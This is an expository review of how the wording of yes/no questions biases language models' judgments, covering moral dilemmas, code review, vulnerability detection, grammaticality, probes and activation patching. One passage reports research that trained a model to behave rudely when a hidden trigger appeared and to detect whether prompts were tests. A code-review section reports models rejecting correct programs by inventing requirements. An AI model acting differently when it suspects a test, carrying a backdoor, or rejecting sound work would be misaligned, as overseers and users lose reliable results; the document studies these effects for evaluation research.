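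For a typical configuration, the stance in free text had a correlation of 0.87 with both the stance in the ratings and $z$, the yes/no stance after the effects of word and position cancel out. The three ways of asking ranked the dilemmas in much the same order, which is consistent with a common judgment behind all three. The question-as-evidence view can also explain this, because a hint that adds the same amount to every dilemma leaves the order unchanged.

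A correlation also can't detect a uniform shift. If a model were 0.3 more favourable to every action in free text than in its ratings, the correlation would be perfect and many of its decisions would still differ. The correlation of 0.87 supports using free text to rank cases, but it is weaker evidence that free text puts the dividing line between verdicts in the right place.

### Ratings against yes and no

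*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) found such a shift between ratings and binary answers. Lu and colleagues had five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, answer as survey respondents with given backgrounds. One task used 210 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The models either rated their support from 0 to 10 or answered yes or no. To compare the two, Lu and colleagues counted ratings above the midpoint as support.

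By that measure, support was 74.5% with ratings and 60.7% with yes/no answers. With digits in place of "yes" and "no", support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did. The prompt always listed 0 first, so averaging the two conditions cancels any preference for a digit or a position. The average is 62.2%, still about 12 points below the ratings, so the word "no" explains little of the shift.

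The difference between formats may come from the threshold for "yes". A respondent who rates a statement 6 out of 10 is mildly in favour, and might reasonably decline to say "yes, I support it". The model's opinion would then be the same in both formats, but its cut-off for answering "yes" would be higher. This would fit a broad version of the distorted-report view, in which the format can move the cut-off as well as favour a word. The original typical-answer view fits less well. Lu and colleagues cite a survey of Honduran households in which people said "yes" more often with binary answers than with a scale, so models that copied this habit would have shifted in the other direction.

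Their second task was to judge whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative. Based on ratings, 39.9% were positive. With the letters K and L as answers, which they took as an unbiased baseline, the figure fell to 24.6%. They swapped the letters' meanings, but the prompt always mentioned "positive" before "negative", so a preference for the last option would produce the same drop. In the reversed pair of yes/no questions, models classed 23.2% of headlines as positive when asked "Is this headline positive?" and 59.3% when asked "Is this headline negative?" In Huang's terms, $b$ is −0.36, a strong pull towards "no". The average of the two percentages is 41.3%, closer to the 39.9% from ratings than the 24.6% from letters was.

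Ratings also vary with wording. Huang asked for them in 24 equivalent forms, which differed in the scale, its direction, the phrasing and whether the model rated the action or the alternative. The typical spread across forms was between 0.10 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, depending on the configuration. The dilemmas spread over at least 1.35 units in every configuration, so the ratings could distinguish most of them reliably, but the sign of $\theta$ is doubtful for a dilemma near zero.

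### From dilemmas to labels

Moral dilemmas are an extreme case for question-framing bias, because people wrote them to be difficult. A moderation system sees many comments that are plainly harmless, and on those the same pull towards "no" would rarely change a label, so the figures of 0.70 and 0.42 can't be assumed to hold for toxicity or jailbreaks. Without an answer key, Huang can't show that the stance left after cancelling the biases is more accurate than either of two conflicting answers. The dilemmas are public, so the models may have been trained on them, along with other people's opinions about them.

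A developer can't count on a measured bias to stay the same, even in one model. Huang asked Sonnet 4.6 some of the same questions twice, seven weeks apart, under the same model name. An order effect shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, while the difference between the "approve" and "oppose" questions stayed at −0.27. Huang could not tell what had changed on the company's side.

The main experiment looked only at outputs, so "a pull towards the word" describes under what conditions the bias appears, not where in the model it arises. Sonnet 4.5 may form a stance and then lose it when selecting the answer word. Equally, the instruction "answer yes or no" may bias the model towards "no" early in its processing, before it forms any stance. Either would produce a large bias with "yes" and "no" and very little with letters. Distinguishing these possibilities requires experiments on the model's internal activations.

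## Whether answers follow what usually comes after such a question

Huang's experiment can show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours the word "no", but not where that preference comes from. On the typical-answer view, it comes from the training data, so how strongly a model favours an answer to a question should match how often that answer follows the question there. If one question is answered "yes" nine times out of ten and another six times out of ten, the model should favour "yes" more strongly on the first. Much of the evidence concerns only the broader question of whether models tend towards common outputs at all.

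### Common outputs and rare ones

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Programmers often apply an operation to each number before combining the results, as when they add squares to find a distance. Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex for small functions that used this order and for others that used the opposite order, such as squaring a sum. They tested all twelve combinations of three ways to combine numbers (such as adding) and four operations on a single number (such as squaring).

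Reversing the order lowered accuracy from 50% to 17%. Of the errors this caused, 75% were correct solutions to the more usual request. In one case, Codex correctly named its function "square_sum" but then wrote code that summed the squares.

Jones and Steinhardt also asked for functions whose names contradicted their descriptions, such as one called "product_plus_2" that should add its inputs. Accuracy fell from 100% to 4.4% when the description included the misleading name, and 80% of the outputs did what the name suggested. They suspect that code on GitHub matches its function's name more often than its description, which is plausible, but they didn't check this by counting either pattern.

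McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, varied the probability of the correct output more directly. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Each message has a single right answer, and how likely that answer is as a piece of English shouldn't matter. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Their follow-up on o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2024, found large improvements, especially on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But o1's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

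In the negation tests by Yoon and colleagues, the newer models GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 also often answered the more common question, the one without "not". For example, they answered "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

All of this makes the typical-answer view more believable, but it isn't direct evidence about yes/no labels. Unlike "Madrid", "yes" and "no" are both very common words, so a general bias towards common outputs wouldn't favour one over the other by much. To explain yes/no labels, the view needs a bias that depends on the question.

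### Wrong labels in the worked examples

Before chat models, people usually got a language model to label text by putting a few labelled examples in the prompt. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) replaced the labels in those examples with random ones. Accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell in any of twelve models, including GPT-3. The models seemed to learn what an answer looks like from the examples and to ignore which label went with which text.

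Accuracy on new texts stayed well above chance, so the models' labels must have depended on those texts. A model that only wrote plausible-looking labels would have scored at chance, so this result doesn't support the typical-answer view. Pretraining had probably already linked an angry review with the word "negative", and a handful of random labels wasn't enough to break the link.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". Small models kept using the labels in their ordinary sense. Large models followed the examples, so their accuracy, scored against the normal labels, fell below chance. A model that scores 20% because it follows reversed labels has told positive and negative reviews apart as well as one that scores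 80% with normal labels. Instruction tuning made models better at learning a new use of the labels, but it strengthened their reliance on the ordinary meaning even more.

So the extreme typical-answer view, that the material hardly affects the answer, was already wrong for these older models on easy tasks like sentiment. Neither experiment reworded a question or ruled out the milder version of the view.

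### Asking for a fix

Someone who asks whether code is correct may have no idea. Someone who adds "and if not, fix it" more often has code that doesn't work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested whether this kind of addition changes the verdict. They took more than 700 programming tasks from three public benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and paired each task with a correct program and a faulty one. Five models judged whether each program met its requirement, under three prompts:

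- Bare question: answer "Yes" or "No" only.
- Explanation: answer, then briefly say why.
- Fix: answer and then, only if the answer was "No", explain the problem and correct the code.

The table gives the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected on the two larger benchmarks.

| Model | HumanEval, bare | HumanEval, explanation | HumanEval, fix | MBPP, bare | MBPP, explanation | MBPP, fix |
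|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |

Asking for a fix led to more false rejections than the bare question did, in every model and on all three benchmarks. Asking only for an explanation made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter but Mistral more lenient.

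On MBPP, GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs after the bare question and 451 when the prompt asked for a fix. It had accepted only 19 faulty programs after the bare question, so asking for a fix could have caught at most 19 more, while it led GPT-4o to reject 267 more correct ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, is the newest of the five and changed much less. Effects of that size are hard to trust here, because Jin and Chen got different results when they ran the fix prompt again later in the study. Claude's rate on HumanEval was 36.0% in the first run and 46.0% in the second. Gemini's rates in the second run were 25.0% on HumanEval and 30.1% on MBPP, slightly lower than its rates for the bare question. The effect on GPT-4o appeared in both runs, but the one on Gemini may be noise.

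Jin and Chen partly attribute the "No" verdicts to the explanations, in which models invent requirements or worry about unlikely inputs. But the prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so unless the model reasoned privately first, the explanation can't have caused the "No". The cause must then be in the prompt, where two of the three steps apply only if the answer is "No".

A fixed preference for the word "No" can't explain the rise, since the answer words were the same under all three prompts. Two of the views still could. On the typical-answer view, a request for a fix mostly appears next to broken code, so "No" is the usual answer. On the question-as-evidence view, the request is evidence that the code is broken or that the asker wants a strict review. Jin and Chen acknowledge that the prompt may have changed the criteria the models applied.

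A mirrored prompt would have helped identify the cause. It could have said "If your answer was YES, write a short release note" and asked for nothing after a "No". If false rejections fell below the rate for the bare question, the one-sided follow-up would be the cause. If they still rose, the cause might be that longer prompts make models stricter.

The explanations also give some support to the distorted-report view. GPT-4o, used as a checker, found 61 of its own replies and 147 of Gemini's in which the explanation contradicted the verdict. In 93% of the GPT-4o cases, the model had rejected a program that its explanation then described as fine. Gemini's contradictions were mostly in the other direction, with a "Yes" followed by a list of faults. But each model wrote more than 2,800 replies with explanations, and GPT-4o contradicted itself in only about 2% of its own.

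The reasons models gave for false rejections look a lot like ordinary bug reports. Of 4,190 such reasons, 48.2% were claims of a logic error, often without an input on which the program would fail, and 13.2% were claims of a mistake at a boundary, such as "<" where "≤" belongs. Jin and Chen suggest that models have learned that such mistakes are common in real code and treat these patterns "as if they were proof" of a fault.

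The obvious remedy is to run the code. Jin and Chen tested both the original program and the model's fix, and overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed. Claude's false rejections on MBPP fell from 61.2% to 27.2%. This is useful to a developer who has tests, but it doesn't show that the model had a better judgment than the one it gave, because the tests included the benchmark's own.

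### Asking for vulnerabilities

Security reviewers often word their questions as if there is something to find. In *Beyond prompting*, Hinrichs, Iannone and Scandariato (2025) tested twenty wordings of the question on 77 Java methods (short units of code) with a known vulnerability and 77 repaired ones. They used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which newer models replaced long ago, and spent 350 hours labelling the replies by hand.

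The table shows how often GPT-3.5 called a method vulnerable. The last column leaves out replies without a clear verdict.

| Question | Vulnerable methods flagged | Repaired methods flagged | Share of verdicts that were "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do vulnerabilities exist in the following code?" | 72 | 66 | 95% |
| "Does the code below contain vulnerabilities?" | 45 | 40 | 60% |
| "Are vulnerabilities absent in the following code?" | 61 | 57 | 84% |
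| "Does the code below have no vulnerabilities?" | 65 | 61 | 85% |

The first two questions mean the same thing, yet the share of methods flagged differs by 35 percentage points. Repairing the code, by contrast, made almost no difference under any of the four wordings.

The typical-answer view predicts this when the model can get very little information from the material. GPT-3.5 may still have used the code. A repair may change only a line or two, so the model could have flagged a method for handling file paths or passwords both before and after the repair. The results show only that it couldn't find the flaw.

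The reversed questions are more informative. If GPT-3.5 had favoured the word "yes", it would mostly have agreed that vulnerabilities were absent, but most of its verdicts were still "vulnerable". The question-as-evidence view predicts this biased but consistent answer when both wordings raise the same suspicion. The typical-answer view also predicts it if people who ask whether their code is free of vulnerabilities usually hear that it isn't.

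Hinrichs and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 analyse the code for potential vulnerabilities and then varied only the question that followed. When asked "Is the code vulnerable?", it flagged 98 of the 142 methods on which it gave a verdict. When asked "Can you find a vulnerability?", it flagged 144 of 150. The second question is close to a request to find a vulnerability, and answering "no" sounds like failing to do so.

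They then tried two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, and found much the same. Asked to think step by step about whether the code had no vulnerabilities, Qwen2.5-Coder reached a verdict on 147 methods and called every one of them vulnerable. These models also predate 2025, and the choice of questions probably exaggerated the problem. Hinrichs and colleagues gave them only the wordings with the best F1 scores in the main study. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of vulnerable methods found. On a set that is half vulnerable, a program that flags everything gets

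$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67.$$

GPT-3.5's best score with a plain question was 0.68. Picking wordings by F1 therefore meant picking the ones that produced the most flags.

### The right base rate and the wrong one

None of these frequency effects shows that a model lacks judgment, because good human reviewers also rely on what is common. A reviewer who has read a lot of time zone conversion code knows that most first attempts are wrong, and so needs less evidence to reject the next one. The sum of prior log-odds and evidence describes this reviewer as well as it describes a model.

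The right base rate for a program in a review queue is the share of faulty programs in that queue. A model that instead uses the share among programs people post with a similar question has an accurate figure for the wrong population. If that share is higher than the queue's, the model may reject too many programs even if it reads the code well.

The results from Jin and Chen allow a rough estimate of the base rate that each model acted on. Let $H$ be the share of correct programs a model accepts and $F$ the share of faulty ones it accepts, so that a positive threshold $c$ means it is reluctant to accept. If the evidence follows the usual normal curves, a reviewer who wants as few errors as possible sets the threshold at

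$$c = \frac{1}{d'} \ln \frac{P(\text{faulty})}{P(\text{correct})}.$$

Conversely, the model's threshold would be the best one if the odds that a program is faulty were $e^{c\,d'}$. The table gives these odds for MBPP, where about half the programs were faulty, so the actual odds were close to 1.

| Model | $d'$, bare question | $d'$, with fix | Implied odds of a fault, bare question | Implied odds of a fault, with fix |
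|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.66 | 1.69 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 1.34 | 1.06 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 0.89 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

Claude told correct programs from faulty ones equally well under both prompts. It answered as a competent reviewer would if they expected three faulty programs for every correct one, and slightly more when the prompt asked for a fix. The odds implied by Mistral's and Llama's answers hardly changed with the fix prompt, but both models became worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones, so the same expectation had more influence on their answers. GPT-4o accepted almost no faulty programs with the fix prompt, too few for a reliable estimate. It rejected about 94% of all the MBPP programs, which would be sensible only if nearly all of them were faulty.

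For the four models in the table, most of the lean already appeared with the bare question. People may tend to ask "Does the code meet the requirement?" about code that has problems.

A reviewer who expects half the programs to be faulty would also use Claude's threshold if they thought missing a fault was three times as bad as a false alarm. Verdicts alone therefore can't show whether a reviewer expects more faults or is more worried about missing them. Some of the "correct" programs may also deserve rejection. Jin and Chen note that a requirement can allow several behaviours, while the benchmark's solution has only one of them. Loosely written requirements might be why Claude rejected more than twice as many correct programs on MBPP as on HumanEval.

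If the problem is a wrong base rate, stating the right one should help, for example that half of the programs are faulty. Laubrock's models responded too weakly to such statements before further training and mostly too strongly after it, so an engineer would have to use labelled examples to check the effect.

### Counting the answers, then changing them

Testing the typical-answer view properly means counting how people answer each form of question in the text a model learned from. This is possible for models with public training data, such as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. The study could run as follows:

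1. Choose about fifty yes/no questions, such as "Is there a bug here?", "Is this correct?" and "Is this safe to run?"
2. Find places in the training data where somebody asks one of them about specific material and gets a reply. Record the verdict, including in replies that never use the word "yes" or "no".
3. Keep separate counts for the pretraining text and for the examples used in instruction tuning.
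4. Put all the questions to the base model and the tuned model, using new material for which half the correct answers are "yes", and measure the offset for each question.

The last step is to plot the offsets against the log-odds of "yes" in the training data. A slope near 1 would mean that the model fully carries over the training frequencies, and a slope near 0 would mean that they have no effect on the offsets. If the base model's offsets follow the pretraining counts and the tuned model's follow the tuning examples, that would support the amended view that later training resets the prior odds.

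Rare questions wouldn't be much use because their log-odds would be too imprecise to place them on the plot. With $n$ replies, of which a share $p$ are "yes", the standard error of the log-odds is about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. If 80% of replies are "yes", the standard error is 0.125 with 400 replies but 0.5 with 25.

Even a clear slope would not rule out the question-as-evidence view, since that view can predict the same prior odds. The slope might also arise because some topics attract both a certain kind of question and a certain kind of answer.

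Fine-tuning avoids the problem with topics, because the experimenter decides which answers are common. The design with two copies of the training data, with opposite usual answers, can be extended to several levels. For one wording, "yes" is the correct answer in 50%, 65%, 80% or 95% of the examples, depending on the version. A second wording gets the remaining "yes" answers, so every version contains the same programs and the same total of each answer. If the model fully adopts these frequencies, its offset for the first wording on new, balanced material should be 0, 0.62, 1.39 and 2.94 in the four versions, and its sensitivity should stay the same. If the offset did not rise with the share of "yes", that would be strong evidence against the typical-answer view.

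The same method would work for requests to fix code. One model would be trained on data where the request accompanies only faulty programs, and a second on data where it accompanies correct and faulty programs equally often. Both the typical-answer view and the question-as-evidence view predict that the first model should reject correct programs more often when a prompt asks for a fix, and that the second should not. On the question-as-evidence view, however, the extra rejections should become rarer once the prompt states that every program in the set comes with the same request.

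## Whether the model holds a judgment that wording does not change

Counting answers in the training data could show where an offset comes from, but not whether the model has a steady judgment of the material. If the distorted-report view is right and GPT-5 has one verdict on the video game response, some measurement should find that verdict however the question is worded. An experimenter can look for it in the model's internal activations or in something other than an answer to a question. Linguists have tried both methods to study models' judgments of grammar.

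### Grammar with and without a question

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" about 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical. The sentences covered eight constructions, and each model judged each sentence ten times. The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered "yes" 74.7% of the time. Eighty people who judged the same sentences were far more accurate on the ungrammatical ones.

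These models are long obsolete, but the dispute about how to test them applies to any model. Since half the sentences were grammatical, each model's accuracy and share of "yes" answers determine how often it accepted grammatical sentences and how often it accepted ungrammatical ones. The table gives both percentages, with the sensitivity $d'$ and threshold $c$ calculated from them.

| Model | "Yes" answers | Grammatical sentences accepted | Ungrammatical sentences accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
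|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 51.0 | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| text-davinci-003 | 89.1 | 94.7 | 83.5 | 0.64 | −1.30 |
| ChatGPT (February 2023) | 75.0 | 82.0 | 68.0 | 0.45 | −0.69 |

The models differed a lot in how readily they said "yes", but all three were poor at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the rules of grammar. They suggested, as speculation, that the models might say "yes" by default when unsure, or that grammatical sentences might be far more common in the training data.

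Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that people can speak well without knowing what "grammatically correct" means. Instead of asking the models a question, they paired each sentence with one that differed only in the feature under test and compared the probabilities the model gave the two. The grammatical sentence nearly always had the higher probability, except when clauses were nested inside each other, where people also scored below chance. The comparison also predicted which sentences people would accept, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 between people's acceptance of a sentence and how improbable it was to the model relative to its partner.

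Hu and colleagues also repeated the original question with the answers people had used, C for correct and N for not correct. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002, which suggests that the answer word had caused the bias. But both davinci models still scored near chance. Even with the best threshold, a $d'$ of 0.64 allows accuracy of only about 63%, so correcting for bias would not reveal much of a judgment in text-davinci-003, at least not one that shows in its answers to a direct question.

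Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued in *Reply to Hu et al* that a person can judge a sentence without seeing the other sentence in a pair. If probability measures grammaticality, a single cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found classified only 58% to 60% of sentences correctly, about the same as asking the model. They also found that Hu and colleagues had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer of C, although the model seems to have written a sentence instead of judging one.

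In a later paper, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why a single cut-off should fail. They assume that a writer has a message $m$ and makes an error with a small probability $\varepsilon$, choosing from $K$ possible errors. For a grammatical sentence $s$ and a partner $s'$ with one error, this gives approximately

$$P(s) \approx P(m)(1-\varepsilon), \qquad P(s') \approx P(m)\,\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{K}, \qquad \frac{P(s)}{P(s')} \approx \frac{K}{\varepsilon}.$$

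Comparing the two sentences in a pair cancels out the probability of their message, but comparing unrelated sentences does not. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

This answers the objection about the cut-off, but the method depends heavily on the experimenter, who has to know which feature matters and write a second version that keeps the message the same. That is often impossible for toxicity, because a polite version of an insult usually has a different message. A difference in probability could then reflect how common each message is.

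### Giving the model a new word for its classification

A technique called concept poisoning needs no matched pairs. In 2025, its developers trained GPT-4.1 to begin its replies with the token "esk" when a text discussed evaluating AI systems, and with "elm" when it discussed deploying them to real users. The texts gave no examples of typical prompts, because examples would have taught the model the researchers' own idea of what a test looks like.

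The researchers then gave the model prompts from benchmarks and from real use, and compared the probabilities of the two tokens at the start of the reply. After they tuned the cut-off, the comparison matched their labels for about 65% of the prompts. Nobody had asked the model whether the prompt was a test, so the wording of a question could not have hinted that it was, and web text contains no usual answer involving "esk". This modest success therefore suggests that the model got some information from the prompts themselves about whether they were tests.

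In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini to reply rudely whenever a trigger appeared in the user's message, and then to begin its reply with "TT" whenever a text it was given was rude. They then asked it 100 factual questions with and without the trigger. The probability of "TT" before the model replied predicted which replies would be rude, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.787. In a control model that had learned to use "TT" for excessive enthusiasm, the trigger did not raise the probability of "TT".

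The developers have since stopped working on the method, partly because of these problems:

- It requires permission to fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning changes the model under study. In a related experiment, training on so much text about testing made the model much more likely to suspect a test.
- The correct labels were the researchers' own judgments. The method disagreed with them most about role-play prompts, and either side could have been wrong.
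- Using the ordinary words "deploy" and "eval" in place of "elm" and "esk" gave 67%, so arbitrary tokens did not improve accuracy.
- The researchers didn't compare "TT" with simpler signs of rudeness, although words such as "Look" and "Yeah" also became more likely at the start of rude replies.

An easier method is to let the model answer a prompt and then ask it what the user was trying to achieve, without mentioning tests. A second model can check that reply for signs that the first model suspected a test. The first model still has to answer a question, but the wording doesn't suggest the answer.

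### A direction for grammaticality

Sentence probability failed to classify single sentences in Leivada and colleagues' test, but a model's internal activations work better. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on these activations to distinguish 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled, then tested the probes on BLiMP, a benchmark of subtler grammatical errors. Across six base models, the area under the curve was 0.71 to 0.79 for the probes and 0.58 to 0.62 for sentence probability.

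The probes also did better than prompting the models for an answer. Wang and colleagues tested this on every model and benchmark by giving the model a few worked examples and comparing the probabilities of "Yes." and "No." as answers, and the probe won each time. But these were base models with at most nine billion parameters, and the smaller ones may have been poor at learning the task from examples. GPT-5, by contrast, seldom gave contradictory answers on Hwang and colleagues' grammar pairs.

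A probe might detect unusual text instead of bad grammar. To test this, Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used a very simple probe on 25 models. They averaged the activations for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction,

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}.$$

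After centring the activations, they classified a new sentence by whether its activations pointed along $\theta$ or against it. In one test, they took the grammatical examples from the least probable fifth of the grammatical sentences and the ungrammatical examples from the most probable fifth of the ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would have learned the wrong rule, but accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model.

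The direction also partly tracks properties other than grammar. Probes fitted to one kind of error succeeded in 55.9% of tests on grammar and 11.2% of tests on other properties, such as whether an event was plausible. Still, base models have internal variables that mostly track grammaticality and can do so when nobody asks about it. Neither study tested whether the same variable keeps its value when a prompt asks whether the sentence is correct or incorrect.

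### Looking for truth without labels

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built consistency between opposite answers into the search itself. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with the answer "No" ($x^-$).
2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average over all "Yes" versions from the former and the average over all "No" versions from the latter, so that the answer word itself is harder to read.
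3. Train a probe $p$, which gives the probability that a version is true, to minimise the loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, but for 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25. The method doesn't use correct answers, though someone still has to decide which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported that the method halved sensitivity to prompt wording in the models of the time.

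A loss of zero doesn't show that the probe has found a judgment that wording doesn't change, because the loss is also zero for any other property that one version has and the other lacks. For example, if every prompt mentions what Alice thinks of a film review, exactly one of the two answers agrees with her, so a probe for "agrees with Alice" also has zero loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) raised this kind of objection. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that the subtraction in step 2 removes the most prominent difference between the versions, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

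Levinstein and Herrmann made a similar argument in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). If a statement is commonly believed, its negation usually isn't, so consistency under negation can't distinguish truth from common belief. They also found that probes trained on plain statements often failed on negated ones.

Such a failure doesn't prove that the model lacks a consistent judgment, though. In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler describe a model's activations for simple statements as roughly

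$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau\, \pi\, t_P,$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $\pi$ is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ separates true from false in both forms, while $t_P$ reverses under negation. A difference-of-averages probe trained only on plain statements learns $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, it separates true from false by an amount proportional to

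$$(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the probe labels true negated statements false, even though $t_G$ still separates them correctly. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels $t_P$. In *The Geometry of Truth*, which introduced the kind of probe Li and Kim used, Marks and Tegmark likewise found that training on statements together with their opposites helped probes generalize to new material.

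For the same reason, a toxicity probe fitted only to "Is it toxic?" prompts may fail on "Is it non-toxic?" prompts, so an experimenter should fit it to both. The most direct recent test across questions is the 2026 work on a label-free subspace, whose readout still worked when the questions were negated. But that readout was fitted to answers to plain questions, so any offset in those answers could have become part of the "judgment" that persisted under negation.

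### Attention to the word "No"

Other researchers have looked for the bias itself inside models. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw information from earlier tokens, giving each a weight. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, studied prompts that contain the instruction to answer "Yes" or "No". They scored each head by

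$$\sum_i \left(A_{i,\text{Yes}} + A_{i,\text{No}}\right)\log\frac{A_{i,\text{No}}}{A_{i,\text{Yes}}},$$

where $A_{i,\text{No}}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to the word "No" in the instruction, and the sum starts where the instruction ends. With weights of 0.3 on "No" and 0.1 on "Yes", a token adds $0.4 \times \ln 3 \approx 0.44$. With equal weights it adds nothing.

In four open models with seven to eight billion parameters, the total score correlated with the model's confidence in "no" at 0.36 to 0.63. The highest-scoring heads overlapped by 74% to 80% across mathematics, logic and general-knowledge questions. A preference that depends so little on the subject looks like a bias from the answer format. It also fits Huang's finding that the printed order of the answer words matters.

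Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned the highest-scoring heads and reduced the lean towards "no". This is limited evidence that these heads cause the lean, because the correct answer to every training question was "Yes". Training other heads on the same questions might also have produced more "yes" answers. Yu and colleagues did stop the training early to avoid overshooting.

In a follow-up, *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) examined whether the bias depends on the model's knowledge. They tested GPT-4o and three small open models, all from 2024. For each model, they sorted questions from seven data sets by whether its knowledge of the answer was correct, wrong or absent. They asked each question in yes/no form and as a choice between two options that meant the same as yes and no, such as a statement and its negation. They then compared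 how strongly the model favoured the negative answer in each format.

The yes/no form produced the stronger lean in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and data set where knowledge was missing. The effect was weaker when the model held an answer, right or wrong, as all three views predict. The difference between formats supports the distorted-report view in particular. For every model except Mistral, merely presenting "Yes" and "No" as options (A) and (B) usually reduced the lean.

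Many of the "no" answers may have meant "I don't know". On questions that Qwen2.5-7B had no knowledge about and whose correct answer was "yes", the model switched 93.8% of its "no" answers to "unanswerable" when that became an option, but only 30.1% of its "yes" answers. Some switching was guaranteed, because Song and colleagues had classed these questions as unknown when the model declined to answer them, but that doesn't explain why "no" answers switched so much more often. The model may have no judgment on such questions for wording to change.

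Song and colleagues also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning usually strengthened the bias towards "no". Huang found that reasoning reduced the largest biases in newer Claude models, so the earlier result may not hold for current models.

### From reading a variable to changing it

A variable that a probe can read, such as the language of a comment, may play no part in the toxicity label. Activation patching tests whether a variable drives the answer by copying its value from one run of the model into another:

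1. Run the model on a toxic comment with the question "Is it toxic?" and record its activations.
2. Run it on a harmless comment with the same question, and replace the activations at one position and layer with the recorded ones.
3. Measure how far the log-odds of "yes" move from the harmless result towards the toxic one.

The usual measure is

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmless}}}{L_{\text{toxic}} - L_{\text{harmless}}},$$

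which is 0 if the copied activations made no difference and 1 if they moved the answer all the way. Copying everything at one position also copies much besides toxicity. To test a probe, the experimenter therefore changes only the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction.

For question-framing bias, the experimenter should apply the same patch to both questions in a reversed pair. In the earlier example, the judgment $j$ was 1 and the preference $b$ for "yes" was 1.5. The table shows how the log-odds of "yes" should change when a patch alters one of these quantities.

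| Change | "Is it toxic?" | "Is it non-toxic?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Judgment from 1 to −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Preference for "yes" from 1.5 to 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

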